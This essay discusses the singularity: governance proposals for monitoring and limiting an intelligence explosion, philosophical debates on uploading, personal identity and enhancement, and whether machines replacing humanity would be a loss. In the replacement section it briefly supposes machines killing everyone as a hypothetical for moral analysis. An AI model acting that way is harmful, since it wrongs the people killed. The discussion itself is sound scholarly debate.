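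Governments have tried to restrict technologies they feared, with mixed results. The United States put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and later executive decisions rolled the restrictions back. The limits on nuclear weapons have lasted, but they have required a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Frightened governments can therefore do more than Vinge allowed, though the nuclear limits control who gets a weapon that already exists, while he was writing about preventing an invention.

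Rivals could overtake a company that slowed down alone, but not if they all had to keep to the same pace. An agreement on pace would also be easier to enforce than a permanent ban on dangerous models. Once a model exists, others can copy its methods or steal it, the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The largest training runs, however, need enormous data centres that are hard to hide, so inspectors might be able to check whether a country had started such a run. Better software would make this harder by steadily reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

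### Proposals for governments

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion before it starts, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow afterwards. Their proposals have three aims.

| Aim | What governments should consider |
|---|---|
| See what is happening | Require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it advances and what goes wrong. Have outsiders test systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside the companies. |
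| Steer and limit the process | Make further development depend on safety measures, or cap how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres and to verify agreements between countries. Keep risky tests off the internet. |
| Adapt to the effects | Write emergency plans and use AI to help governments respond faster. Give courts, legislatures and citizens AI tools to detect abuses of power. Pay for better medical defences against biological attacks. |

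They also suggest public support for safety research and for treatments of neglected diseases, which companies may have too little reason to pursue. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share information about incidents, run war games and make clear how they would respond if another country greatly expanded its automated research.

Reporting is the natural first step, since a government can't limit a process it doesn't know about. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and existing rules either don't properly cover that use or don't specify what to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but they choose which ones. Chan and colleagues compare permanent auditors with the official inspectors who supervise nuclear plants and banks.

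Limits on development carry more risk. A government could abuse them, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one, and any delay postpones cures. Several people who made these proposals work for companies the rules would cover. They might favour rules their employers can afford and smaller rivals can't, though mandatory inspection would restrict their employers as well.

Some people who don't expect an intelligence explosion also support closer monitoring. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with the *AI 2027* team, backs independent audits, transparency from developers and steps to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

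## Whether changed people would still be human

Writers on the singularity often treat two outcomes as one. Technology could change people until they were very unlike anyone alive today, or machines could replace them. Vinge thought the first outcome, in which humans "would become their own successors", was the best people could ask for. The biologist Gregory Paul and the AI expert Earl Cox argue for the second. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* counts them among the "extinctionists", who see human life as ruled by suffering, death and desires that nothing fully satisfies.

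If people change instead of dying out, they can ask whether they are still human. The answer depends on which of four things the word means:

- a member of the biological species *Homo sapiens*
- a being with a human nature, meaning the traits typical of people
- the same person as before the change
- a member of the moral community, with the rights that people owe one another

### What technology can change so far

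Doctors already edit patients' genes. In November 2023 Britain approved the first treatment that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for two inherited blood disorders. It alters cells from the patient's bone marrow, so the patient's children do not inherit the change. Changes made to an embryo can pass to later generations. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a court later sent him to prison.

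Brain implants are still in small trials. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, had enrolled 21 people by January 2026. Its device picks up signals through about a thousand electrodes and lets people with paralysis control a computer by thinking about moving. This is still far from the company's early aim, which Nautilus describes as "neural lace", an injectable mesh that connects the brain directly to computers.

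The other two changes exist only as proposals. *Uploading* means running a copy of a brain on a computer. In its simplest form, a machine scans the brain, usually destroying it, and a computer uses the scan to imitate it. In *gradual replacement*, tiny devices replace the neurons one at a time, each device first learning to do its neuron's work.

In October 2024 researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 600,000 times as many. Simulating a brain also takes more than a wiring map, which shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, or how the connections change as the animal learns. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, and nearly forty years later they still could not reproduce everything the worm does.

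The table gives the most natural answer for each meaning of "human".

| Still human as... | Gene editing | Brain implant | Gradual replacement | Scan and upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member of the species | Yes, though edited families might become a new species over many generations | Yes | Yes, while the body lives | No |
| A bearer of human nature | Depends on which traits change | Mostly | In behaviour, but less and less in biology | In behaviour only |
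| The same person | Yes, for an adult patient | Yes | Probably | Disputed |
| A member of the moral community | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the mind stays conscious | Yes, if the copy is conscious |

### Species and human nature

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in *On Human Nature* (1986) that species have no fixed nature. A species is a lineage, one branch of the tree of life, and an organism belongs to it because of its ancestry. Evolution works on differences between members of a species, and a trait that everyone shares today may disappear later. A child who can never learn a language is therefore as human as any other. An alien that looked and thought exactly like a person would not be human, because it would not share our ancestry.

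If being human depends on ancestry, neither implants nor gene editing can make a living person stop being human, because they can't change who that person's ancestors were. If edited people had children only with one another for long enough, their descendants might become a new species, though no single child would be the first to belong to it. Posthumans with extraordinary abilities could therefore still be *Homo sapiens*, but an upload could not, because it is copied from a human being rather than born to one.

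Edouard Machery replied to Hull in *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008). He agreed that no set of traits makes someone human, but argued that people still have a nature, made up of the traits they tend to share because of how their species evolved. It includes walking on two legs, even though some people can't, but not the belief that water is wet, because people learn that from experience.

Biologists and psychologists can study human nature as Machery defines it, but his definition doesn't determine who is human. Someone who edited out their capacity for jealousy would lack a typical human trait and still be human. Human nature would change only if so many people did this that jealousy stopped being typical. A critic who wants to show that enhanced people are no longer human needs a stronger idea of human nature, the kind that Hull's argument rules out.

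Kurzweil treats change as the defining human trait. In the questions and answers that accompany his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines humans as "the species that seeks—and succeeds—in going beyond our limitations". He makes a similar point in a WNYC Studios radio interview, *The Future Brain*, arguing that tools have been part of who people are ever since someone picked up a stick to reach a higher branch.

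This is a reasonable description of human history, but it can't be used to decide who is human, since someone content with their limitations is human too. Kurzweil also argues, in *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), that nonbiological intelligence should count as human because it comes entirely from human civilisation and will be based partly on a working model of the human brain. If so, machines that replaced everybody could count as human, and the difference between changing people and replacing them would disappear. In the same article he accepts that people will become "less human from a literal standpoint". He seems to mean that they will be less biological but will carry on what he values most about humanity.

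### Whether an uploaded mind would be conscious

The moral sense of "human" need not match the biological one. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, compares "person" with words such as "child" and "chrysalis", which describe a stage in a life. A human being exists before becoming a person and may continue to exist afterwards, for example in a permanent coma. Parfit thought human beings could have most of their special moral status only while they were persons. If that status depends on having a certain kind of mind, an upload might have it too.

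An upload without any experiences would have a much weaker claim to rights, and nobody would gain much by surviving as one. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) argues that a good enough copy of a conscious brain would also be conscious. He asks what would happen if chips replaced somebody's neurons one at a time, each responding to every signal exactly as the old neuron did. The person would behave as before and still say they were conscious. Their experience might vanish suddenly, fade away or continue.

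If consciousness vanished suddenly while a brain was being uploaded neuron by neuron, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would make the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded gradually, the person might at some point see only in black and white but sincerely describe the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. He concludes that consciousness would probably continue throughout, and that an upload organised in the same way as the brain would be conscious too.

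It is less clear that fading is impossible. People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. But these patients walk into furniture, whereas the person in Chalmers's example would behave normally in every way. Chalmers's argument also assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does that matters to the mind. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller sees little reason to expect an exact functional copy of a brain to have similar experiences, or any at all.

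Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but adds that nobody knows how neurons could be either. He predicts that most people will stop doubting that silicon can be conscious once their friends and relatives have partly artificial brains and behave as they always did. He may be right about public opinion, but these people would behave the same way whether or not they were conscious, so their behaviour could not settle the question.

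### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Even if consciousness continued throughout, the person at the end might not be the same person as at the start. Chalmers imagines a man named Dave who has 1% of his brain replaced with a perfect artificial substitute every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that one such replacement would kill him, so he is still Dave after the first month. The same reasoning applies to every later month, so the man with a completely artificial brain is still Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to name the month in which Dave died or accept that he died gradually. But ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and few people think that this kills anyone.

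Psychological accounts of identity support Chalmers's conclusion. On these accounts, two people at different times are the same person if the later one's memories, intentions and character come from the earlier one's in the right way. The version Parfit defended for many years also required enough of the same brain. Dave survives on that version too if his brain can stay the same brain while its material changes.

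Eric Olson, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, rejects psychological accounts because he thinks people are animals. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) argues that anyone who denies this must also deny that human animals exist, that they can think, or that people are the thinking beings located where they are. An animal can live with an artificial heart and, on the usual version of this view, with an artificial brain. Dave would therefore survive if the chips were inside his skull and his body stayed alive. But if the chips passed their work to a computer by radio until all his thinking took place there, Dave would still be the animal and would not have moved to the computer.

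Parfit objected to animalism by describing a head transplant. If surgeons attached your head to someone else's body, most people would expect you to wake up, but most animalists have to say that the owner of the body wakes up with your face and memories. According to Olson (2015), Parfit came to believe that each person is the part of a human animal that does the thinking. Olson replies that this view is inconsistent with every psychological account, including Parfit's own. If the thinking part is a brain, for example, it can't travel to a computer as information, and neither can the whole animal.

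Chalmers suggests that if Dave can survive a replacement that takes years, he can probably survive one that takes hours or minutes, and perhaps one that happens all at once. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* describes a stronger version by Keith Wiley and Randal Koene. Replacing a brain at 1,000 neurons a second takes about 1,000 days. If the rate rises in small steps, no step seems large enough to turn survival into death. Wiley and Koene then argue that instant replacement is no different in principle from scanning a brain and building an artificial one elsewhere, so people survive both procedures or neither.

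Weber answers that speed matters for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces one part of your car at each service, you still have your old car, but if it replaces every part overnight, you have a new one. His explanation is that an object lasts only if its established parts are the main cause of its continuing, and a new part becomes established by working alongside the old ones.

In Weber's simplified example, an object has 100 parts, and each new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part changes per unit of time, 97 of the 100 are established at any moment. The number falls to 85 if five parts change per unit and 70 if ten do. By the same arithmetic, only one part would be established if 33 changed per unit. A brain could therefore remain the same brain if it changed slowly, but not if it changed all at once. Weber concludes that it is reasonable to expect to survive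 gradual replacement but not copying.

This answers Wiley and Koene, but only if a person's survival depends on the survival of their brain or whatever takes over its work. Nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become established. Weber also accepts that there must be either a sharp limit on the speed people could survive or a range of speeds at which their survival would be indeterminate.

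The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are more pessimistic. They argue that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, which they think no material thing can survive, and that gradual uploading faces the same problems. Most people would say that a watch is still the same watch after a repairer takes it apart and reassembles it, which seems to be a counterexample. But the repairer uses the same pieces, while an upload contains none of the original brain.

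### Copying a brain

A scan that left the brain unharmed would result in two people. Chalmers calls them BioDave, who still has the original body, and DigiDave, who wakes up in the computer. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave, and so keeps Dave's friends and possessions, and that DigiDave is somebody else. Destroying the original brain would not change DigiDave, so if he isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could make him Dave. By this argument, anyone who uploaded themselves destructively would die and leave a copy behind.

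A supporter of the psychological account could add a rule that people survive only if they have exactly one successor. Olson points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that a harmless scan that created DigiDave, a digital successor, would then end Dave's existence, although nothing had happened to his body. Martians could be scanning your brain now, in which case you would cease to exist in mid-sentence without anyone noticing. Another rule would make Dave whichever successor is closest to him, which is BioDave, the biological one, if he is alive and DigiDave if not. But whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on whether someone else, BioDave, is alive.

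In Olson's other example, two societies have a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death in 1951. The British society wants to create a replica to question about his work, because it thinks questioning Wittgenstein himself would be cruel. The Austrian society wants to bring back the man himself to attract visitors. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan, so the view that uploading moves a person into a computer implies that there is no difference between a person and a replica.

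Olson considers these puzzles symptoms of a deeper problem, which is that people are material things, and moving a material thing requires moving at least some of its matter. Nobody can send a shoe by telegraph, however detailed the message. Kurzweil tries to avoid this problem by describing a person as a pattern that lasts while matter flows through it, like the shape of a stream rushing past rocks. The same pattern could then appear in a computer. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, and that a person could then have many instances, just as a book has many copies.

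Olson objects that a pattern can't do anything or change. If someone moves chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs have a new pattern, but the square pattern itself hasn't changed. People do change, for example when they fall asleep. A person can therefore have a pattern but can't be one, and copying a thing's pattern doesn't move the thing. This is a strong objection to Kurzweil's wording, though he could say instead that he wants to preserve the pattern, whether or not it is him.

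Parfit similarly held that identity is not what matters in survival. He considered a case in which surgeons separate the two halves of a brain and put them into different bodies. The original person can't be identical to both of the people who wake up, but is related to each in the way that matters. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for optimists about uploading. On this view, Dave would survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. The view doesn't settle practical questions such as which of them would own his house.

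*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* uses Parfit's view to challenge people who hope to upload themselves. They need identity to be only a matter of psychological or physical patterns, because otherwise uploading wouldn't preserve it. But according to Parfit, if identity is only that, it isn't what matters, and they lose their main reason to want to survive. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, asks whether uploading might serve people's interests just as well even if it couldn't move them to a computer. That may depend on what they want, since someone who wants their book finished could be content to let a digital copy finish it, but the copy wouldn't comfort someone who is afraid of dying.

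Philosophers disagree on these questions. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a copy from new matter. Of these, 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that the person would survive, and 31% that the person would die. Among those who held a psychological view of identity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who held a biological view. Chalmers is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading, but would hesitate before a destructive scan.

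### Minds that grow and merge

Even if people remained themselves after uploading, they might not if they lived forever. Vinge argued in 1993 that a mind with a fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. To live indefinitely, it would have to grow, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self once it had grown enough. It would be everything the original was, but also vastly more.

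Chalmers thinks people could survive even a complete redesign of their minds if it happened one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last. He and Vinge could both be right. If a mind forgot nothing but doubled in size every century, the original would make up about a million-billionth of it after 5,000 years, even though its continuity was never broken. The mind might still remember its first life perfectly but care about almost nothing that had mattered to it then.

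In 1998 Vinge compared this kind of change with the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. The child comes from the embryo, but calling the child an enhanced embryo would leave out most of what happened. The comparison also shows that losing fellow-feeling for an earlier self does not always mean that the earlier self has died. Hardly anyone feels close to the embryo they grew from, but animalists believe that everyone was once an embryo.

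A mind that only grew would still have a single history. If it could also copy and merge parts of itself, like Vinge's strongly superhuman minds, it would be hard to say where one person ended and another began. Suppose Dave is an upload. On Monday he makes a hundred copies of himself to work on a problem, and on Friday they combine their memories into one mind. If one copy committed a crime on Wednesday, the combined mind remembers committing it, but also remembers the weeks of the 99 copies that were innocent. It is not clear whether a court could justly punish this mind, or how many votes Dave should have had in an election on Thursday.

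Vinge therefore thought that even a benign singularity would contradict some of people's deepest beliefs about what they are, as well as ending humanity's central role. Cases like Dave's complicate laws and customs that depend on counting people. They threaten membership in the moral community less, because a mind could still suffer, reason and care about others even if nobody could say whether it was one person or a hundred.

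## Whether a posthuman future would be a loss

A posthuman could belong to the moral community and still live a life that nobody today would want. Some philosophers think that much better health, intelligence and feeling would be among the best things that could happen to people. Others think the change would destroy equality, freedom or the things that make life worth living. Most of these philosophers wrote about enhanced people rather than machines, and few had a sudden singularity in mind. But their arguments mainly concern the outcome, so most apply however it comes about.

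### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, considers three capacities that technology might raise far above the current human maximum: staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and he sets aside costs, dangers and effects on society.

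His main argument starts from what people already want. They put air bags in cars, pay for schools and try to overcome irrational fears. Few say they want a very long life, but their answers depend on how the question is asked. In one survey, only 27% said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Old people also value life more than others expect. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not have given up any of their remaining life in exchange for excellent health.

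Bostrom thinks that people with the most ability are often the keenest to gain more, as when a gifted musician practises harder than someone with no ear for music. If gains in ability are worth having throughout the human range, it would be odd if they stopped being worth having exactly where that range ends. He therefore calls his view a "conservative extension" of traditional values. He admits that the musician may have cared more about music from the start, in which case the extra practice is weak evidence of what greater ability is worth.

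He also argues from our ignorance of what posthuman lives would be like. A tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley has good reason to think the land beyond it contains something valuable. Small children can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, and people may likewise fail to see the value of feelings that only posthumans could have. But a larger range of possible lives contains worse ones as well as better ones. The argument makes it likely that some posthuman lives would be excellent, without showing that any particular change would lead to one.

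### Equal rights and designed children

People differ greatly in strength, intelligence and character, yet liberal democracies give them equal rights. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that this equality depends on an essential quality all human beings share, which he calls "Factor X". On this view, if some people changed themselves and lost that quality, the reason for treating everyone as equals would disappear.

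Bostrom replies in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that Fukuyama seems to treat respect as a fixed quantity, which newcomers can gain only if others lose it. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and people who are not white, and this did not require others to lose theirs. Bostrom also distinguishes dignity as a right to basic respect from dignity as excellence of character, and sees no reason posthumans could not have both. The bioethicist Leon Kass fears that people who mastered their own nature would end up like the contented, shallow inhabitants of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that the rulers in that novel deliberately stunt most people's minds, which is the opposite of enhancement.

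The history of civil rights shows that people can extend rights to new groups. It is less reassuring about a group far more capable than everyone else, because that group would decide whom to include. Ordinary people and posthumans would both have full moral status if being able to reason and care about others is enough to qualify. If status instead rises with ability, ordinary people might rank below posthumans, much as animals now rank below people.

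The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to people designing other people. Children can question their upbringing and later reject it, but they can't do the same with genes that somebody chose for them. Habermas worries that knowing about this choice could limit how they see their own lives, and that they would not be equals with the person who designed them.

Bostrom answers that genes chosen by parents leave a child as much freedom as genes left to chance, and that good health or self-control gives a child more options than it takes away. In the 1970s, people predicted that children would suffer severe psychological damage on learning that they had been conceived in a test tube, and the prediction proved false. Bostrom's reply answers the claim about harm well but is weaker on equality, because parents who selected for musical talent to get a violinist would have a power over their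 child that no one has when genes are left to chance. Habermas's objection does not apply to adults who choose to change themselves.

### What Agar thinks people would lose

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports *moderate enhancement*, which raises abilities to levels within or close to the present human range. He rejects *radical enhancement*, which goes far beyond that range (Blackford 2021, *Destiny and Desire*). Agar borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods, which Danaher (2014) illustrates with chess in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement*. Prize money is an external good that chess happens to produce, while planning an attack is an internal good because it exists only in the playing. More ability generally brings more external goods, but past some point it may destroy internal ones. For example, an extra 100 IQ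 points might improve somebody's life, but an extra 500 might make it worse.

Agar does not think that posthumans would be inferior. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace people with "pod people" who have no emotions and are glad to be rid of them. The pod people's lives go well by their own standards, but it would still be a mistake for a human to choose to become one. Agar (2014) similarly writes in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that chimpanzees are not objectively inferior, although his own values make it wrong for him to become one.

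Suppose Anna and Ben have played chess together every Thursday for twenty years, and then Anna gets an implant that makes her vastly more intelligent. She could win any tournament, but she now sees the best move at once, so she has nothing to work out and already knows how each game with Ben will end. Bostrom would tell her to find harder challenges, and he adds that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. This works better for music than for chess, because a contest, unlike a song, has to be difficult to be enjoyable. Agar is right about the chess, since Anna might find a better game but could not play it with Ben.

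Anna's friendship with Ben is a harder case. Agar compares relationships between enhanced and unenhanced people to those between adults and children, which can be loving but not equal. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, replies that intelligence is only one source of shared interests, and that couples of very different ability could still enjoy food, travel and conversation. If Ben had an implant too, Agar would expect their interests to drift apart. Davies sees no reason to assume this, since a music lover who outgrew Bach would probably still love music. Anna and Ben might therefore stay friends, though perhaps no longer as equals.

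If they did lose the friendship, a cleverer friend would not make up for it, because Anna values Ben himself and not just good company. Davies concludes that Agar's argument doesn't need special human values. A young radical who fears becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father has a reason to resist that change, even though she would still be human after it. The argument is therefore strong for people who, like Anna, care a lot about what they would lose, and weak for people who have few attachments or dislike who they are.

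Making the change slowly would not necessarily prevent the loss. Agar points out that people would want to avoid dementia however gradually it came on. Davies has a fairer example, because it doesn't assume the result is an illness. A young couple in love go into politics, and over the years their marriage becomes an arrangement to please voters. Neither regrets it in the end, but if they had foreseen it, they would have had good reason to resist.

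Growing up seems to be a counterexample to Agar's argument, since children lose interest in much of what they love and nobody thinks they should stay children. Agar answers that most children want to grow up, so it makes sense to judge their choices by what their adult selves will think. He says the same of adults who expect to undergo radical enhancement. This concession leaves his argument with little force against people who are already determined to change.

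Agar also worries that people who could always improve themselves would never reach anything like adulthood, when their values settle. Davies compares them to people walking along an endless beach that keeps getting slightly nicer. Some might walk forever, but most would eventually find a spot good enough and stop there.

Blackford notes that people often make choices that will change their values, such as having children or joining the army. They can usually observe others who have already made the same choice, but nobody has met a radically enhanced person. He therefore recommends approaching radical enhancement in moderate steps, with time to take stock after each. This is sensible advice for ordinary medical progress, but an intelligence explosion might not leave time to follow it.

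### Whether a very long life would become tedious

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a fictional woman who takes an elixir that keeps her at age 42. After 300 years everything bores her, so she stops taking it and dies. Williams thinks people need *categorical desires*, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, which give them a reason to go on living. Someone would eventually run out of these desires unless their character changed, and if it changed enough for them to acquire new ones, they might no longer be living the life the original person had wanted to prolong.

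Blackford collects several replies. Martha Nussbaum suspects that the argument reflects Williams's own temperament. Richard Momeyer observes that the world is too varied to exhaust, and that hunger and sexual desire return however often people satisfy them. Bostrom adds that people who could live for a thousand years would not have to. Elina also had that choice, and she lived for about three good centuries before she chose to stop.

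Vinge argues that an unchanging mind that lived forever would come to resemble a repeating tape. His objection to endless life is similar to Williams's, but it rests on the mind's fixed capacity rather than a fixed character. A mind with limited capacity must eventually forget or repeat itself, and if it has forgotten its earlier experiences, it need not be bored when they recur, unlike Williams's Elina, who suffers because she remembers. An unchanging mind might therefore be happy, and the objection would have to be that its life was pointless.

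Both problems can arise in very long lives, not only endless ones. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that Williams's reasoning applies equally to both. Vinge and Bostrom both see mental growth as the way out, but a mind that grows enough loses the aims it started with, which is the other half of Williams's dilemma. People accept a smaller version of this loss whenever they outgrow the ambitions of their youth. Bostrom imagines Beethoven still alive today. He might be a rigid old grump who talked only about his early successes, or he might have kept developing as an artist, and nobody can say in advance which.

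Agar once raised the more practical problem that people who did not age would become afraid to leave the house. Suppose a trip to the cinema carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. The average loss is about 21 minutes of life for someone with 40 years left, but nearly nine hours for someone with 1,000 years left, which is a lot to lose for one film. Davies replies that hardly anybody thinks about risk this way, and that a longer life would not make people better at it. A society of people who lived that long would also have a strong reason to make its roads and cinemas safer.

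### A "sinister elite"

Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would be a safer route to the singularity than building AI. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge took this seriously because millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly. He thought a being designed from scratch might be kinder than one built on "fang and talon".

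The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi feared genocide, because a posthuman species might see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary people might strike first. They wanted the law to treat inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. Bostrom answered that the tallest 90% of the population could already gang up and kill the shortest 10%, but laws and institutions prevent this. He also expected a continuous range of differently enhanced people rather than two distinct groups.

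Bostrom's comparison with height is imperfect because being tall doesn't help people evade the law. Institutions protect the weak partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore them, but radically enhanced people could be. His argument that people would fall along a continuous range of enhancement is more convincing, as long as enhancement spreads gradually and widely. If the first enhanced people could use their new intelligence to enhance themselves further, a gap could open before anybody else had access.

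In a review of Agar's *Humanity's End*, Bronstein (2010) doubts that access to enhancement would be wide. Many of the world's poor can't get treatment for malaria, so they would not be able to choose enhancement. Agar suggests that people who stopped ageing would have so many years at stake that they might be tempted to test risky treatments on people who still aged. The sociologist James Hughes hopes instead for a democracy in which humans, posthumans and chimpanzees have common rights. Bronstein and Agar ask how people would come to accept this when they give chimpanzees so little protection now.

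Unequal access is a stronger objection than the others to how a posthuman future might come about, because it doesn't depend on posthuman life being bad. The better that life is, the more people lose by being shut out of it. But unequal access is a reason to share enhancement, or to delay it until sharing is possible, not a reason to think nobody should ever have it.

### Replacement by machines

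In Vinge's best case, people would become their own successors, and knowing where they came from would temper any injustice. They would treat those who chose to stay as they were kindly, perhaps even letting them believe they were in charge. Machines that had not developed from humans might instead take over from them.

Ted Chu defends a succession of this kind in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), which Blackford discusses at length. Chu argues that the universe has been evolving since the Big Bang and that this need not stop with humanity. He thinks humanity should create non-biological "cosmic beings" that go on evolving without us, and he values peace and happiness mainly as means to that end. He considers it self-indulgent to treat human happiness as the final goal.

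Blackford asks where this duty is supposed to come from. Chu does not believe in a personal God who could command it, no human law or moral system contains it, and most people do not want it. Blackford doubts that a goal could bind people regardless of what they value. He prefers a future that people can at least understand and want, in which they end poverty, halt ageing and spread into space.

There is therefore no such duty, but a more modest defence of succession remains. Someone who values knowledge, joy and love wherever they occur might be glad for machines to have more of them than people ever did. Bostrom's account of dignity also supports this view, since he says dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its origins. The defence works only if the machines have experiences, because otherwise nobody would be left to enjoy anything, however much the machines achieved.

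Even conscious and happy machines might not make up for the loss of humanity. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose view Davies describes, thought that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. Someone who smashed a beautiful statue to make a finer one from the pieces would have destroyed something worth cherishing. Cohen thought a large enough gain could outweigh this reason, but his view explains how a person could admire the machines and still mourn humanity.

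How the replacement happened would matter at least as much. If machines killed everyone, they would do those people a terrible wrong, however good the world that followed. If people had fewer and fewer children and the last of them died content, nobody would be wronged in that way, though Cohen's reason for regret would remain. Descent from humans would not guarantee a good future either, since Vinge's elite would also be descended from humans.

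### Whether the new era would be beyond good and evil

Vinge pictured a future in which minds could know one another completely and live as long as the universe allowed. He thought that, from another angle, this future looked much like the worst case he had imagined. He concluded that the new era was "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He argued that this frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds connected only by slow, narrow channels such as speech, whereas after the singularity minds would grow, merge and share their thoughts directly.

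His conclusion doesn't follow, because only some moral ideas depend on separate minds. Promises, property, punishment and fair shares all require telling one person from another, so they would be hard to apply to minds that copy and merge themselves, as Dave's did. But cruelty would still be wrong, because a merged mind's agony would be bad however many people it counted as. Ordinary morality also already deals with minds that change, such as those of children, religious converts and people with dementia.

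Vinge's essay relies on moral ideas that are supposed to stop applying. He calls extinction a bad outcome and hopes that people who stay unaltered will be treated kindly. He also thinks some ethics would survive, and mentions a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributes to Good, though he could not find the source: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The rule extends an old moral idea to minds of very different power. Vinge admits that it is hard to say what the stronger side would gain by following it. The same is true of much ordinary kindness, which people usually still consider good.
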